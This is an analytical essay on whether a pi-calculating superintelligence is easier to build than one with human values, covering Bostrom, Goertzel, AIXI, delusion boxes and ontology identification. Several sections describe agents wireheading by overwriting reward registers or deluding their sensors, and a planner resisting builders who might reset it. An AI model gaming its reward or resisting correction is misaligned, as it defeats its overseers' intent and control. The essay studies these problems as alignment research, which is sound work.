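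His early writing mostly supports his account. He had already distinguished understanding from caring in his 2006 argument with Hibbard, and the 2007 essay concludes that a safe genie must share its user's values. But he sometimes wrote as though the difficulty was conveying the information. In *Magical Categories* he described the real problem of Friendly AI as "one of communication", because no set of examples could fully convey the boundary of a category like "good". In a comment on *Fake Utility Functions*, he wrote that verbal instructions would hardly make a powerful AI safe if it "did not already know what we wanted".

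An AI that knows what people want already contains most of the long description, but it might still not care. Its builders would have to make that knowledge guide its choices, and the length of the description doesn't show how hard that would be.

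## What exactly did Bostrom claim in 2012 and 2014?

Bostrom said that a simple goal is easier to give a machine than human values at least six times in three years. He did so twice in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), three times in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and once in a short paper that December, *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014). He was surer in some places than in others, and he didn't always compare the same two things. (Page numbers are those of the book's first edition.)

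| Place | The simple goal | The alternative | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 paper, section 1.1 | "easier to create" | Human-like values and dispositions | None |
| 2012 paper, conclusions | "probably technically easier" | Human welfare, moral goodness or another complex purpose | None |
| *Superintelligence*, p. 107 | "easier to create" | Human-like values and dispositions | A comparison of two measuring programs |
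| *Superintelligence*, p. 116 | "in fact technically a lot easier" | Human welfare, moral goodness or another complex purpose | Nothing beyond p. 107 |
| *Superintelligence*, p. 187 | Writing it out in code "might work" | Any plausible human value, "hopelessly out of reach" | The difficulty of coding "happiness" |
| *Hail Mary* | "may be relatively easy for us to program" | What humanity would want on reflection, "far beyond our ability to code" | None |

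### What did he compare in 2012?

In section 1.1 of the 2012 paper, Bostrom claims that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values and dispositions. He gives no argument for this and moves on to the orthogonality thesis.

In the conclusions, Bostrom now compares a superintelligence that has the simple goal of calculating pi with one that values human welfare, moral goodness or some other complex purpose that its designers choose. Valuing such a purpose is different from having human-like values. A machine might care about human welfare yet have nothing else in common with people, and a faithful copy of human dispositions might be vain or cruel.

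Bostrom notes in the same paper that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives. Its makers would then get human-like values without having to specify them, and would have to do extra work to make it care only about pi. So the unqualified claim in section 1.1 is true, at best, for AI that people design from scratch.

In the conclusions, Bostrom also adds the words "probably" and "technically". "Technically" seems to limit the claim to engineering difficulty, leaving aside what anyone would want to build. "Probably" expresses a doubt that is missing from section 1.1, and Bostrom doesn't explain the difference.

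### Easier, but not easy

In footnote 4 of the paper, Bostrom denies that orthogonality makes it "practically easy" to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. This can seem to contradict his claim that an AI with a simple goal is easier to build than one with human values, because the footnote also applies to simple goals such as calculating pi.

The two statements are compatible because one task can be easier than another without being easy. Suppose it takes nine years to work out how to make any chosen goal reliably govern a superintelligence. If writing the pi goal then takes one more year and writing human values takes eleven, the pi goal would take 10 years in total and human values would take 20.

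The size of the shared work determines how much the difference matters. If the shared part takes 90 years, the totals are 91 and 101 years, and choosing pi saves only about 10% of the work. A commenter in *Superintelligence 9* described one problem that might belong to this shared part. Given enough computing power, people know how to optimize within a fixed domain, but they don't know how to make a machine optimize the state of the universe without settling in advance how it should model the universe. A superintelligence that gathers computers to calculate pi may need a solution as much as a superintelligence that looks after people does.

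The footnote also weakens the warning about carelessness. If even the pi goal is hard to install, a careless team that tries to build a pi calculator may end up with something else. Bostrom treats success as an assumption when he says we could predict a superintelligence's behavior from its designers' wishes if we can suppose that they can make it stably pursue the goal they set.

Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky's work for a reason to think that human values would be hard to install. He drew on Omohundro's two papers on AI drives, which he calls "pioneering", to explain why a pi calculator would be dangerous. He cites nobody for the sentence comparing the two kinds of goal, and the comparison seems to be his own.

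### Goertzel's objection

Bostrom's paper drew criticism in April 2012, a month before the date of the journal issue that carried it. The criticism came in a written debate, published as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), between Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who chaired the company Novamente. Muehlhauser recommended the paper to Goertzel and asked which parts did not persuade him.

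Goertzel quoted the sentence about pi from the conclusions and correctly replied that Bostrom "gives no evidence for this assertion". Bostrom gave no argument for the claim in either place, and the references in footnote 4 are about the general problem of installing goals.

Goertzel allowed that the orthogonality thesis might be true, but questioned why it matters what is possible in principle. He proposed an Interdependency Thesis instead, that intelligence and final goals are "in practice highly and subtly interdependent", so each level of intelligence makes some goals much more likely than others. He thought a superintelligence was unlikely to have the goal of calculating pi, because calculating pi doesn't require superintelligence. He expected that if somebody built such a machine and connected it to the real world, it would lose its original goal and end up with a "less idiotic" one.

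Bostrom could accept much of Goertzel's Interdependency Thesis. He also thinks some goals are more likely than others in practice, because some take less work to install. But he is describing the builders' work, while Goertzel is describing how the AI develops afterward. They could both be right, since builders might find it easy to give an early AI the goal of calculating pi, and the AI might then lose that goal as it became more intelligent. Goertzel therefore disputes the prediction that a superintelligence will have such a goal, but leaves open which goal is easier to write.

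Muehlhauser answered a week later with two arguments. He couldn't see why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal was stupid and replace it, when it has an instrumental reason to protect that goal. He also wrote that a machine whose final goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis would "simply be very good at solving the Riemann hypothesis". These arguments support the claims that a superintelligence could have a simple goal and would keep it, but they don't show that such a machine is easier to build.

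Bostrom also argued that a superhuman AI would almost certainly optimize for something other than what humans want, because human wants are complex, fragile and poorly understood. This prediction about what people will build depends on human values being hard to get right, and it would hold even if it were just as hard to give an AI the goal of calculating pi.

Goertzel had not explained how a machine would lose its goal. A commenter in *Superintelligence 9* later suggested that an AI might want to keep its goal but fail, because an AI that redesigns itself has to predict how a more capable successor will behave and could get this wrong. The commenter thought that an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips was unlikely to last through many redesigns, and that survival and reproduction were more likely to last. This is a reasonable but speculative reply to Muehlhauser. It doesn't give human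 values any advantage over calculating pi, because a goal of promoting human welfare could get lost in the same way.

Muehlhauser and Goertzel never returned to the sentence about pi. Goertzel doubted that "optimizing" would describe a superhuman mind any better than a dog's idea of an "eating and mating power" describes a person. Muehlhauser told readers to judge Bostrom's paper for themselves and referred them to Omohundro on why advanced AI would tend to optimize. Goertzel closed by saying that both sides were relying on intuition, and that this included his own confidence that OpenCog, the AI system he was building, would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly.

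Some readers discussed the example, and one pointed out that many people happily devote their lives to mathematics such as the study of pi. They prove theorems about it, compete to write the shortest program that prints it, and build custom supercomputers to calculate it. Building them draws on many sciences. This partly answers Goertzel's remark that pi doesn't require superintelligence, since computing more digits takes better machines.

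The example shows that a highly intelligent mind can be devoted to pi. It is weaker evidence that a mind could care about nothing else, because people who love pi also have a full set of human values. For the same reason, it provides no evidence about whether an AI would be easier to build without those values.

Another reader challenged the idea that simple goals are easy to install. The reader imagined a computer with a million sensors and a thousand actuators, where no sensor detects the number of paperclips in the universe. If the machine counted the paperclips it saw, it could meet its goal by putting one paperclip in a box lined with mirrors. The reader thought that defining a goal in the real world was a very hard problem, separate from maximizing a goal already defined, and that the same computer could design better microchips without any such real-world goal.

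This argument is about how much work it would take to build the whole machine. It supports Bostrom's footnote because it implies that simple goals are hard to build, without implying that human values are any easier. It applies more to paperclips and sand grains than to digits stored in the machine's own memory, which the machine can count without observing the outside world.

### The programmer in a hurry

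Bostrom repeats the sentence from section 1.1 almost word for word on p. 107 of *Superintelligence* and adds a reason. He asks readers to compare a program that measures how many digits of pi a computer has calculated and stored in memory with one that "reliably measures" how far the world has achieved a more meaningful goal, such as human flourishing or global justice.

This is good support for the claim that a simple goal is easier to write, but it doesn't address how hard it is to make a planner pursue what the program measures. Bostrom also asks for reliability only in the second program. An unreliable measure of flourishing would be easy to write, for instance one that averages the answers to a happiness survey. He doesn't ask here whether a digit counter would stay reliable while a superintelligence tried to raise the count.

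Bostrom then says that a "meaningless reductionistic goal" is easier for humans to code and also "easier for an AI to learn". The remark about learning is new in 2014. If he is right, the claim could hold even if programmers never write an AI's goal by hand. He gives no argument for the remark. One possible reason is that a trainer can check a digit of pi exactly, while people disagree about what counts as flourishing. But learning to calculate pi is not the same as coming to want nothing else, since a pocket calculator can produce digits of pi without wanting anything.

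He uses both kinds of ease to predict what a certain sort of programmer would do:

1. A simple goal is easier to code and easier for an AI to learn.
2. A programmer wants to get a seed AI working by the quickest route, and doesn't much care what it does as long as it behaves in an impressively intelligent way.
3. So the programmer gives it a simple goal.

Bostrom does not estimate how many programmers are like this, or how likely one of them is to finish first. Pi is also a strange choice for a programmer who wants impressive behavior. An early AI confined to a laboratory could calculate pi well by running a standard algorithm, which an ordinary laptop can do. A programmer who wanted to impress people would do better to reward the AI for winning games or passing exams. Programs can score those too, so the argument is stronger for goals that a program can easily check than for pi.

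Some readers saw the claim without reading about this programmer. According to Afflictor, Bostrom adapted part of the book for the online magazine Slate. The extracts in Afflictor and in HotAir's *You should be terrified of superintellligent machines* (2014) both end with the two measuring programs, so their readers would have learned why a simple goal is easier to write but not why anyone would choose one.

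### From easier to likelier

Chapter 8 reuses the sentence about pi from the 2012 conclusions but changes "probably technically easier" to "in fact technically a lot easier". In the preface, Bostrom lists "probably" among the qualifiers that he placed "carefully and deliberately", so its removal suggests that he had grown more confident, though he also warns there that many of the book's points are probably wrong. He had grown more cautious about whether one could build a superintelligence that values human welfare. In 2012 he wrote that this might be possible with deliberate effort, but in 2014 he said only that he would consider later whether it might be possible.

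The comparison of two programs on p. 107 doesn't fully justify the stronger wording. It makes "a lot easier" plausible for writing the goal, but the sentence on p. 116 is about building a superintelligence that has the goal. As the example with 90 years of shared work shows, making one part of a project much easier may make the whole project only slightly easier.

Bostrom then concludes, as he had not in 2012, that without a special effort the first superintelligence may have "some such random or reductionistic final goal". He argues in the chapter that human extinction is a plausible default outcome of creating superintelligence. In this argument, orthogonality supports only the claim that a superintelligence could have a goal indifferent to people. The claim that such goals are easier to build turns that possibility into a reason to worry about the first superintelligence. Bostrom still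 hedges with "suggests" and "may", and admits that the reasoning has loose ends.

"Random" and "reductionistic" also mean different things. A goal picked at random could be extremely long and hard to write. In *Hail Mary*, Bostrom gives two other ways an AI could get a "random" value: programmers might try to install a complex value and fail, or they might build a system without clearly specifying any value. Nobody in either case picks a simple goal to save work, so the danger he describes doesn't depend entirely on simple goals being easier to install. Even if pi were as hard to install as human values, a team that aimed for human values and missed could still cause a disaster.

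Goertzel reviewed Bostrom's book in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). He complained that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often present arguments that a terrible outcome is possible as if they showed that it was likely. The complaint is only partly fair to p. 116 of the book, where Bostrom gives a reason for moving from possible to likely but says little to defend it. Goertzel also found that nearly all the book's core ideas had appeared earlier, or at about the same time, in Yudkowsky's writing. This is truer of the book's account of complex human values than of its programmer in a hurry, because Yudkowsky thought in 2001 that giving an AI only the goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis would take extraordinary stupidity, while Bostrom's programmer only has to be rushed and uninterested in what the AI will do.

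The caveat in footnote 4 is missing from chapter 7. Bostrom's note at the corresponding point only refers readers to his 2012 paper and one by Stuart Armstrong. He devotes a later chapter to the problem of installing goals, which he calls "tough". But someone who stopped reading after chapter 8 would know that a pi calculator is much easier to build than a benevolent superintelligence, and might not realize that the calculator could also be very hard to build.

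### Why is "happiness" hard to code?

Bostrom argues most fully in Chapter 12 that human values are hard to install. He starts by ruling out a list that gives a value to every possible situation. A tic-tac-toe board has at most 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements of crosses, noughts and empty squares, so a programmer could score them all. Bostrom argues that anything much more complicated has too many situations to list, so the AI needs a general rule. His programmer therefore has to define happiness in code.

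Bostrom expects readers to underestimate this task, and compares it to vision. Finding the pepper jar in a kitchen seems effortless, but the brain has to reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from the eye's noisy signals. He thinks our wishes seem simple for the same reason that seeing does, which is that we don't notice the work the brain is doing.

Bostrom returns to pi on p. 187 and is more careful than on p. 116. He says that writing out the whole goal in code "might work" if we only wanted the AI to calculate digits of pi and didn't care about any other consequence. Nobody wants only digits of pi, or only a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, regardless of what else happens.

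A critic quoted in *Superintelligence 20*, another session of the online reading group on the book, used the comparison with vision to argue against Bostrom. Computer vision is a central problem of AI, and Bostrom assumes researchers will solve it on the way to superintelligence. The critic thought getting an AI to understand ethics as people understand it today was one of the easier problems in the field.

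This is a strong objection to the comparison. A superintelligent pi calculator would probably also need to see and understand people, if only to overcome their resistance, so building those abilities wouldn't count as extra work required by human values.

Bostrom's partial answer concerns timing. An unintelligent AI may be unable to represent any value that means much to people, and a superintelligent one may resist having its goals changed. Programmers therefore can't just wait until the AI understands human values before installing them. They can install the pi goal at the start, because even a primitive machine can represent a count of digits. This advantage is separate from how many lines of code the goal takes. It would shrink if, at some middle stage, an AI understood people well and still let them change its goals.

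### Could a simple goal do some good?

In December 2014, Bostrom suggested research into AI goals that are simple enough to install and still likely to do people some good. A goal such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible may be relatively easy to program but is unlikely to be safe. Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate humanity's wishes might turn out well, but it is far beyond anyone's ability to code. Bostrom was looking for goals between these two, and he named the approach after the Hail Mary, a desperate long pass in American football.

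One version relies on acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate do each other favors because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. Programmers would give their AI a minor extra goal of having alien superintelligences, if any exist, make a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file. Making the file would take the aliens very few resources. In return, the AI would use some of its own resources as the aliens wanted, and some of the aliens might want humans to do well.

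Bostrom combines the goals in a formula. Leaving out a tiny extra term, it is

U = U₁ × (1 + γ × U₂)

where U₁ is the AI's main goal, U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that make the file, and γ sets how much the AI cares about this. Suppose that the programmers fail to install human values and U₁ comes out as the number of paperclips. The AI controls 100 billion galaxies, and γ is 0.1. If 1% of the alien AIs make the file, the AI's utility rises by a factor of 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.001. It would therefore give up as much as 0.1% of its galaxies, or 100 million, for this trade. (Bostrom's figure is a billion, which seems to be a slip.) Suppose that the aliens get 1% of that benefit, that 1% of them have any concern for humans, and that this concern has a 1% weight in their decisions. People would still get 100 galaxies.

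The scheme depends on aliens, their predictions and their goodwill, and Bostrom presents it as a fallback. But it shows that he didn't think every easily programmed goal had to be worthless to people, and that he was looking for exceptions.

One reason Bostrom gives for choosing a file is that programmers might be able to specify a data structure, and an AI might be able to recognize it, without definite assumptions about what the physical world is made of. He had considered an earlier version in which the AI would copy physical structures that aliens build, but one drawback was that programmers would have to express space, time and matter in code. This difficulty is another reason to think that digits of pi, which are data, make an easier goal than paperclips or grains of sand.

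## Is calculating digits of pi really a simple goal?

The phrase "calculate the digits of pi" could describe a program that prints digits, a planner that tries to raise a number in its own memory, or an agent that wants correct digits to exist in the world. These take very different amounts of work to specify, and a short description of one doesn't make the others simple.

### A program that prints digits

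The English mathematician John Machin discovered the following formula, which William Jones published in 1706:

π = 4 × (4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239))

Each arctangent is a sum that needs only ordinary arithmetic:

arctan(1/x) = 1/x − 1/(3x³) + 1/(5x⁵) − …

Three terms for 1/5 and one for 1/239 already give 3.1416. Each further term for 1/5 shrinks the error by a factor of about 25, adding about 1.4 digits, so a million digits take roughly 715,000 terms. The program takes about 200 characters in a language that handles very long whole numbers, such as Python. A commenter on the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Goertzel called it "a line of code", which is only a slight exaggeration.

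This program has no goal. It has no model of the world, doesn't compare actions and doesn't assign values to outcomes. If someone unplugs the computer, the program stops, and nothing in its 200 characters could make it resist. A faster computer would only make it print digits faster. Pi has a very low Kolmogorov complexity because such short programs can print its digits, but this doesn't show that a program that has the goal of calculating them would also be short.

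To get from here to a superintelligence whose goal is to calculate pi, someone has to add a planner and a world model, and then make the planner aim to produce digits.

### A planner that watches a register

The quickest way is to count the digits in a memory register, a small piece of storage inside the computer, and to use the count as the planner's utility function:

U = number in the register

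The goal "calculate digits of pi" is very short. A routine adds 1 to a register each time it produces a digit, and the designers hope the planner will keep running the routine.

In his 2008 talk on AI drives, Omohundro described how a chess robot can go wrong. The robot will have some register that counts its wins, and if its utility function rewards making that number as big as possible, it can add to the number without playing chess.

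The shortcut is even more tempting for pi. A 64-bit register can hold any whole number up to about 18 quintillion. A machine that calculated a billion digits per second would need about 585 years to reach that number by counting digits, but a single instruction can write it directly. A planner that understands its own memory will choose the instruction, which is not cheating under its utility function.

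This is called wireheading, in which an agent directly raises its own measure of success instead of achieving what its designers wanted to measure. The name comes from 1950s experiments in which rats neglected to eat because they could activate a wire connected to the pleasure centers of their brains.

### AIXI and the delusion box

More intelligence doesn't solve the problem. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, has unlimited computing power and learns as well as any agent could. At each step it receives an observation and a reward, then picks the action with the highest expected total future reward. It doesn't know its environment, so it averages over every program that could be producing its inputs. Shorter programs get more weight, and a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. Hutter remarks in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that the equation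 for AIXI fits on a single line.

AIXI receives its reward as an input. To make AIXI calculate pi, someone would have to connect that input to a device that gives one unit of reward for each new correct digit. AIXI would maximize the reward, not the number of digits, so it would take over the device if it expected to get more reward that way than by calculating. According to *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Dewey (2011) similarly argued in *Learning What to Value* that agents that learn from rewards will change their surroundings to collect the reward, whether or not this achieves what their designers intended.

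Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. Their "delusion box" sits between an agent and the world, and the agent can program it to replace its observations with any others. They considered four agents, all variations on a single design based on AIXI:

| Agent | What it tries to get | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
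| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward signal, between 0 and 1 | Fixes the signal at 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, as soon as possible | Shows itself the shortest sequence that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself something trivial to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible | Avoids using it constantly, because it learns little from its own program |

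The argument about the reinforcement-learning agent compares two averages. Let P be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it can earn without the box. Using the box brings at least P on average. Leaving it alone brings at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once

P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that earns 0.5 by honest work switches to the box when it is about 67% sure the box is there, and one that earns 0.9 switches at about 91%. If the box is there, exploring will eventually make the agent sure enough to switch. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with supporting arguments, and offer proofs only where they can.

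Pi allows a defense against self-delusion that chess doesn't. Suppose the utility function measures the longest correct run of digits among the agent's observations, and checks every digit itself. The agent can still program the box to show it digits of pi, but the box then has to calculate them, so the agent can't delude itself without doing the task.

This defense works as long as the agent can't alter the check. In the part of Ring and Orseau's model that produced the table, the agent can change its observations but not its own code. On a real computer, the check is itself software. If the planner's utility is whatever number that software reports, the planner can raise it by rewriting the software, and the designers have the same problem they had with the register. They need a planner whose utility depends on whether the digits are correct rather than on what the software reports.

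### What counts as a digit?

Omohundro proposed fixing the chess robot by stating its goal "in terms of what you actually want to happen in the world". For pi, the utility would then be the number of correct digits that exist. Bostrom assumes that such a count is easy when he compares two measuring programs, but the designers would have to settle several questions about it, and a careless answer to any of them could ruin the result.

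| Question | Careless answer | What the machine might do |
|---|---|---|
| What is a stored digit? | Any physical pattern that some code translates into a digit | Nothing, because with a suitable code a heap of sand already spells out pi |
| Do copies count? | Yes | Store the digit 3 as many times as possible and never work out the next one |
| What makes a digit correct? | It matches pi at its own position | Fill spare memory with random digits |
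| Does a digit still count after the machine erases it? | Yes | Calculate and erase forever, leaving nobody any digits to read |

Random digits are right one time in ten. A trillion of them would earn about 100 billion points with no calculation, so a machine that ran short of computing time but not memory would have good reason to guess.

All these questions have sensible answers. The designers could specify a type of memory chip and a code for reading it, and score only the longest unbroken run of correct digits, starting from the first digit of pi, stored on a single chip of that type. The whole rule might fit on a page, which nobody expects of a rule for human flourishing. But the rule refers to memory chips, which the planner can identify only through its model of the world.

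### Connecting the goal to a model

A programmer can write a chess program's model of the world in advance, because that world consists only of the board and the rules. The physical world is too complicated for this, so a powerful agent has to learn its model. Its designers must then define its goal in terms of a model that doesn't exist yet.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to do this. The agent first works out a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the model rather than from the observations themselves. Hibbard compares this with how he thinks about his dogs. When he can't see or hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. A film of happy dogs wouldn't change this judgment, because he knows that films are make-believe.

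Hibbard tested the idea on a small world with three switches, each on or off. The agent can see two and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. The switches follow a fixed pattern, except that one has a 1% chance of going the wrong way at each step. The agent can also use a "delusion box" to replace what it sees. If it does, it loses sight of the two visible switches, the possible slips add up, and its guesses get worse, so it leaves the box alone. Hibbard acknowledges that he has worked through examples and has not proved that some broad class of agents would avoid deluding themselves. He also notes that in a world without random slips, an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer need to look at the switches.

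The designers of a pi machine would have to describe the memory chips well enough for the agent to find them in its own model. Hibbard allows almost any kind of description, including text, pictures, sounds and mathematics. The agent searches the model for something that fits the description. If nothing fits, it fails or keeps searching, and if several things fit, the goal is ambiguous. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work. He assumes a method for matching descriptions to the model exists, but doesn't explain it. Matching is easy in his examples because the model has only a few variables, but in a model of the whole world it could be most of the work.

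Matching is even harder with AIXI. *Ontology identification*, an article on open problems in AI alignment, explains that AIXI's theories of the world are arbitrary programs that predict its inputs. Such a program may contain a model of every atom in the room, but designers know only what its outputs mean, such as predictions of the next bits from a webcam. They have no general rule for finding an atom, or a memory chip, inside the program. They could reward AIXI for seeing pictures of memory chips full of digits, but it would then arrange to see such pictures, whether or not the chips existed.

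### When the model changes

An agent that learns may replace its model with a better one, and its goal may refer to things that the new model doesn't contain. Peter de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. (An agent's ontology is its model of what its environment contains.) He gave the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, in which case it no longer has a definition of what it wants.

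De Blanc also worked through a case small enough to calculate. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. Most people would tell it to go to the new right-hand end, but if its goal is defined as "position 4", it will stop one step short.

De Blanc's solution is to have a program search for the translation between the two models that makes their predictions match as closely as possible, both about what the agent will see and about where each move will take it. He ran the search ten times from random starting points. The best translation matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, almost with certainty, and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle positions. With its goal translated this way, the agent goes to the right-hand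 end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take far too much computation for a large model.

AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal concerns only its inputs, and the possible inputs stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since people build agents to change the world, and a reward is only a stand-in for those changes. A designer therefore has to deal with wireheading if the goal is defined by inputs, or with changes of model if it is defined by the world. In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom cites de Blanc among the reasons why an agent might rewrite its own goal, but he doesn't return to the problem when he writes that a pi calculator is probably easier to build.

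This problem affects a goal about pi less than one about temperature, because no discovery in physics will change pi's millionth digit. Only the part of the goal that refers to physical storage is at risk, since a discovery could change how the agent describes a memory chip or what it thinks a stored digit consists of.

### Paperclips and diamonds

Unlike the goal of calculating digits of pi, a goal about paperclips has no mathematical part. The wiki entry *paperclip maximizer* defines such an agent as one that maximizes the number of paperclips that exist, not the number it sees, so its designers would have to solve the matching problem.

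A commenter on the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Goertzel illustrated this problem in 2012 with a machine that settles for one paperclip in a mirrored box. The commenter argued that even a genie able to solve any mathematically defined problem would be incredibly difficult to turn into a paperclip maximizer, and harder still if the machine was to add new hardware to itself. The commenter thought people who don't know the field miss this because human minds treat things such as paperclips as basic.

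One reader replied that a machine that didn't understand that objects persist out of sight wouldn't be much of a threat. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a machine could understand that paperclips persist and still have a goal that refers only to what its camera shows. Another reader suggested that publishing a formal description of a paperclip maximizer would be dangerous, but the commenter dismissed this as a "dog ate my homework" excuse.

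Three years later, Yudkowsky himself presented a version of this difficulty as an open problem. In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), he asked for a program that would make as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. He chose diamond because chemistry gives it a precise definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The utility function adds up the time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way.

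Even here, an early version of the page evidently gave the number of bonds as three, until a reader asked whether it should be four. Each carbon atom in graphite bonds to three others, so a machine built to the early wording would have made graphite instead of diamond.

Yudkowsky still considered the problem extremely hard even with a corrected definition and unlimited computing power. He concluded that the complexity of human values isn't the only reason it's hard to give an AI the right goal.

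*Ontology identification* illustrates this with a variant of AIXI that considers only universes of classical atoms, as physicists imagined them around 1900. Its model labels each carbon atom with the number 6 and lists the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts the 6s that bond to exactly four other 6s, which seems to be what the designers want. But the real universe obeys quantum physics, a possibility the agent can't consider. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its best explanation is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It then tries to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside that computer, and it is hard to guess what it would do in ours.

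A better agent would update its idea of carbon when it learned about protons and neutrons. It would then have to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon. The article compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person once we know that minds have parts and chimpanzees have some of them. If the agent were unsure, it could ask its programmers, but its goal would also need a definition of "programmer", and that definition could fail in the same way.

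According to the article, an agent would probably face such problems long before it discovers new physics, for example when it finds a more efficient way to represent what it already knows. As a partial remedy, the article suggests limiting the agent to models in a format that people can read, with objects, categories and causes. Designers could then refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Hibbard's small example uses such a format. But if the best model in that format is a simulation of some other program, designers again can't see the objects in it.

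Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on Yudkowsky's page that he doubted that the diamond problem was much easier than "what we really care about".

### Which machine does the claim need?

Bostrom wrote of a superintelligence that "places final value on nothing but calculating the decimals of pi". The printing program doesn't qualify, because it has no final goal. The planner with the register has one, but it is a large number, not pi. Taken literally, Bostrom's claim is about the agent that values correct digits in the world. Much of the claim's appeal, though, comes from how short the printing program and the register goal are.

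A machine that cares about human welfare would also need a goal that refers to the world and keeps its meaning when the machine's model changes. *Ontology identification* argues that people who can't solve this problem for diamonds probably can't solve it for much more complicated values. The designers of a pi machine and of a benevolent machine would both have to solve it, but the pi machine would otherwise need perhaps a page of definitions, rather than a specification of what is good for people. So pi is probably still the easier goal, but if Christiano is right about where most of the work lies, it may not be much easier.

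A weaker claim than Bostrom's literal one is enough to support his warning about careless builders. A team in a hurry could build the planner with the register, which would have a very short goal that doesn't involve people. This machine would stop calculating pi, but the warning applies if it would still be dangerous after it stopped.

### Would a failed pi maximizer be safer?

A machine that had filled its register might keep acting, like Bostrom's agent that wants only 32 paperclips but keeps rechecking its count. Suppose that agent has made its paperclips and is 99% sure that there are exactly 32 and that all of them meet the specification. Suppose also that each round of checks halves its remaining doubt. Ten rounds raise its confidence to about 99.999%. The next round adds less than a thousandth of a percentage point, but that is still a gain, so the agent will run the check unless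 some other action has a higher expected utility.

Similar doubts remain once the register is full, because the memory could fail or somebody could reset it. Bostrom also argues that a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in one small region of space would still have reason to collect resources from everywhere else to defend that region. This argument would also apply to an AI that cares only about a memory register, since a register is a very small region of space.

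Ring and Orseau reached a similar result with their delusion box. They changed the model so that the environment could rewrite the agent's code. In the simple case they considered, the code can only stay the same or become that of a "simpleton" whose reward is always 0. The box can give the maximum reward at every step while the original code survives, so the reward-maximizing agent keeps its code intact and behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival. It can still reason and observe, because it has to falsify only the reward. The goal-seeking agent generally has to blind itself to use the box, so it may first look for a safe state, which it could reach by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

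Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the reinforcement-learning agents of their day might never become superintelligent, because such an agent doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. If so, a machine that wireheads might be too limited to defend its register. But this depends on the design, and Ring and Orseau's agent does account for threats to its own code.

Tomasik (2014) suggests, in an argument he calls speculative, that many agents won't wirehead because they will be either too dumb to know how or smart enough to see that it would defeat their present goals. The second reason doesn't apply to the planner with the register, because raising the number is its present goal.

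The outcome probably depends largely on when the planner finds the shortcut. If this happens early, its builders will see a full register and no digits, and they can switch the machine off and correct the goal. If it happens only after the planner has become powerful enough to resist them, the planner has a reason to stop them, because they are still the people most likely to reset the register.

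## Does a shorter goal make a machine easier or likelier to be built?

Even if a goal about pi has a shorter definition than one about human flourishing, getting from there to Bostrom's warning about the first superintelligence takes several more steps, which he never wrote out in full. The argument seems to go like this:

1. An AI's intelligence and its final goal are separate parts, so builders could give the same planner either goal.
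2. Builders have to specify the goal.
3. The longer the specification, the more work it takes.
4. A simple goal has a short specification, and human values have a long one.
5. So an AI with a simple goal takes less work to build than an AI with human values.
6. Developers take the easiest route to a working AI.
7. So the first superintelligence is likelier to have a simple goal than human values.

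Line 5 is the claim that an AI with a simple goal is easier to build than one with human values, and line 7 is the prediction that makes carelessness dangerous. Even if every other line is true, the prediction can only be that a simple goal is more likely than human values, not that it is the most likely outcome, because a developer who accepted any goal would have even less work to do.

### Can builders swap one goal for another?

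The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, defended the idea that intelligence and goals can vary independently. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), he argued that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely wide range of goals. In an earlier draft, he had written "any goal". In the published version, he also wrote that his arguments make the conclusion more likely but don't prove it for machines that people could build.

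In the classical picture the conclusion is trivial, because designers can replace one utility function with another. Armstrong therefore looked for methods that would also work with neural networks, evolved programs and copies of human minds. He didn't compare what the methods would cost, but they don't all favor the same goal:

| Method | What the builders do | Which goal takes less work? |
|---|---|---|
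| Replace the utility function | Take out one function and write another | Pi, if its function is easier to write |
| Copy or imitate a human mind | Start with a person's goals and alter them if necessary | Human goals, because an obsession with pi takes an extra step |
| Add a supervisor | Attach a routine that measures progress and punishes or erases the rest of the AI if there is none | Pi, because a program can count digits |

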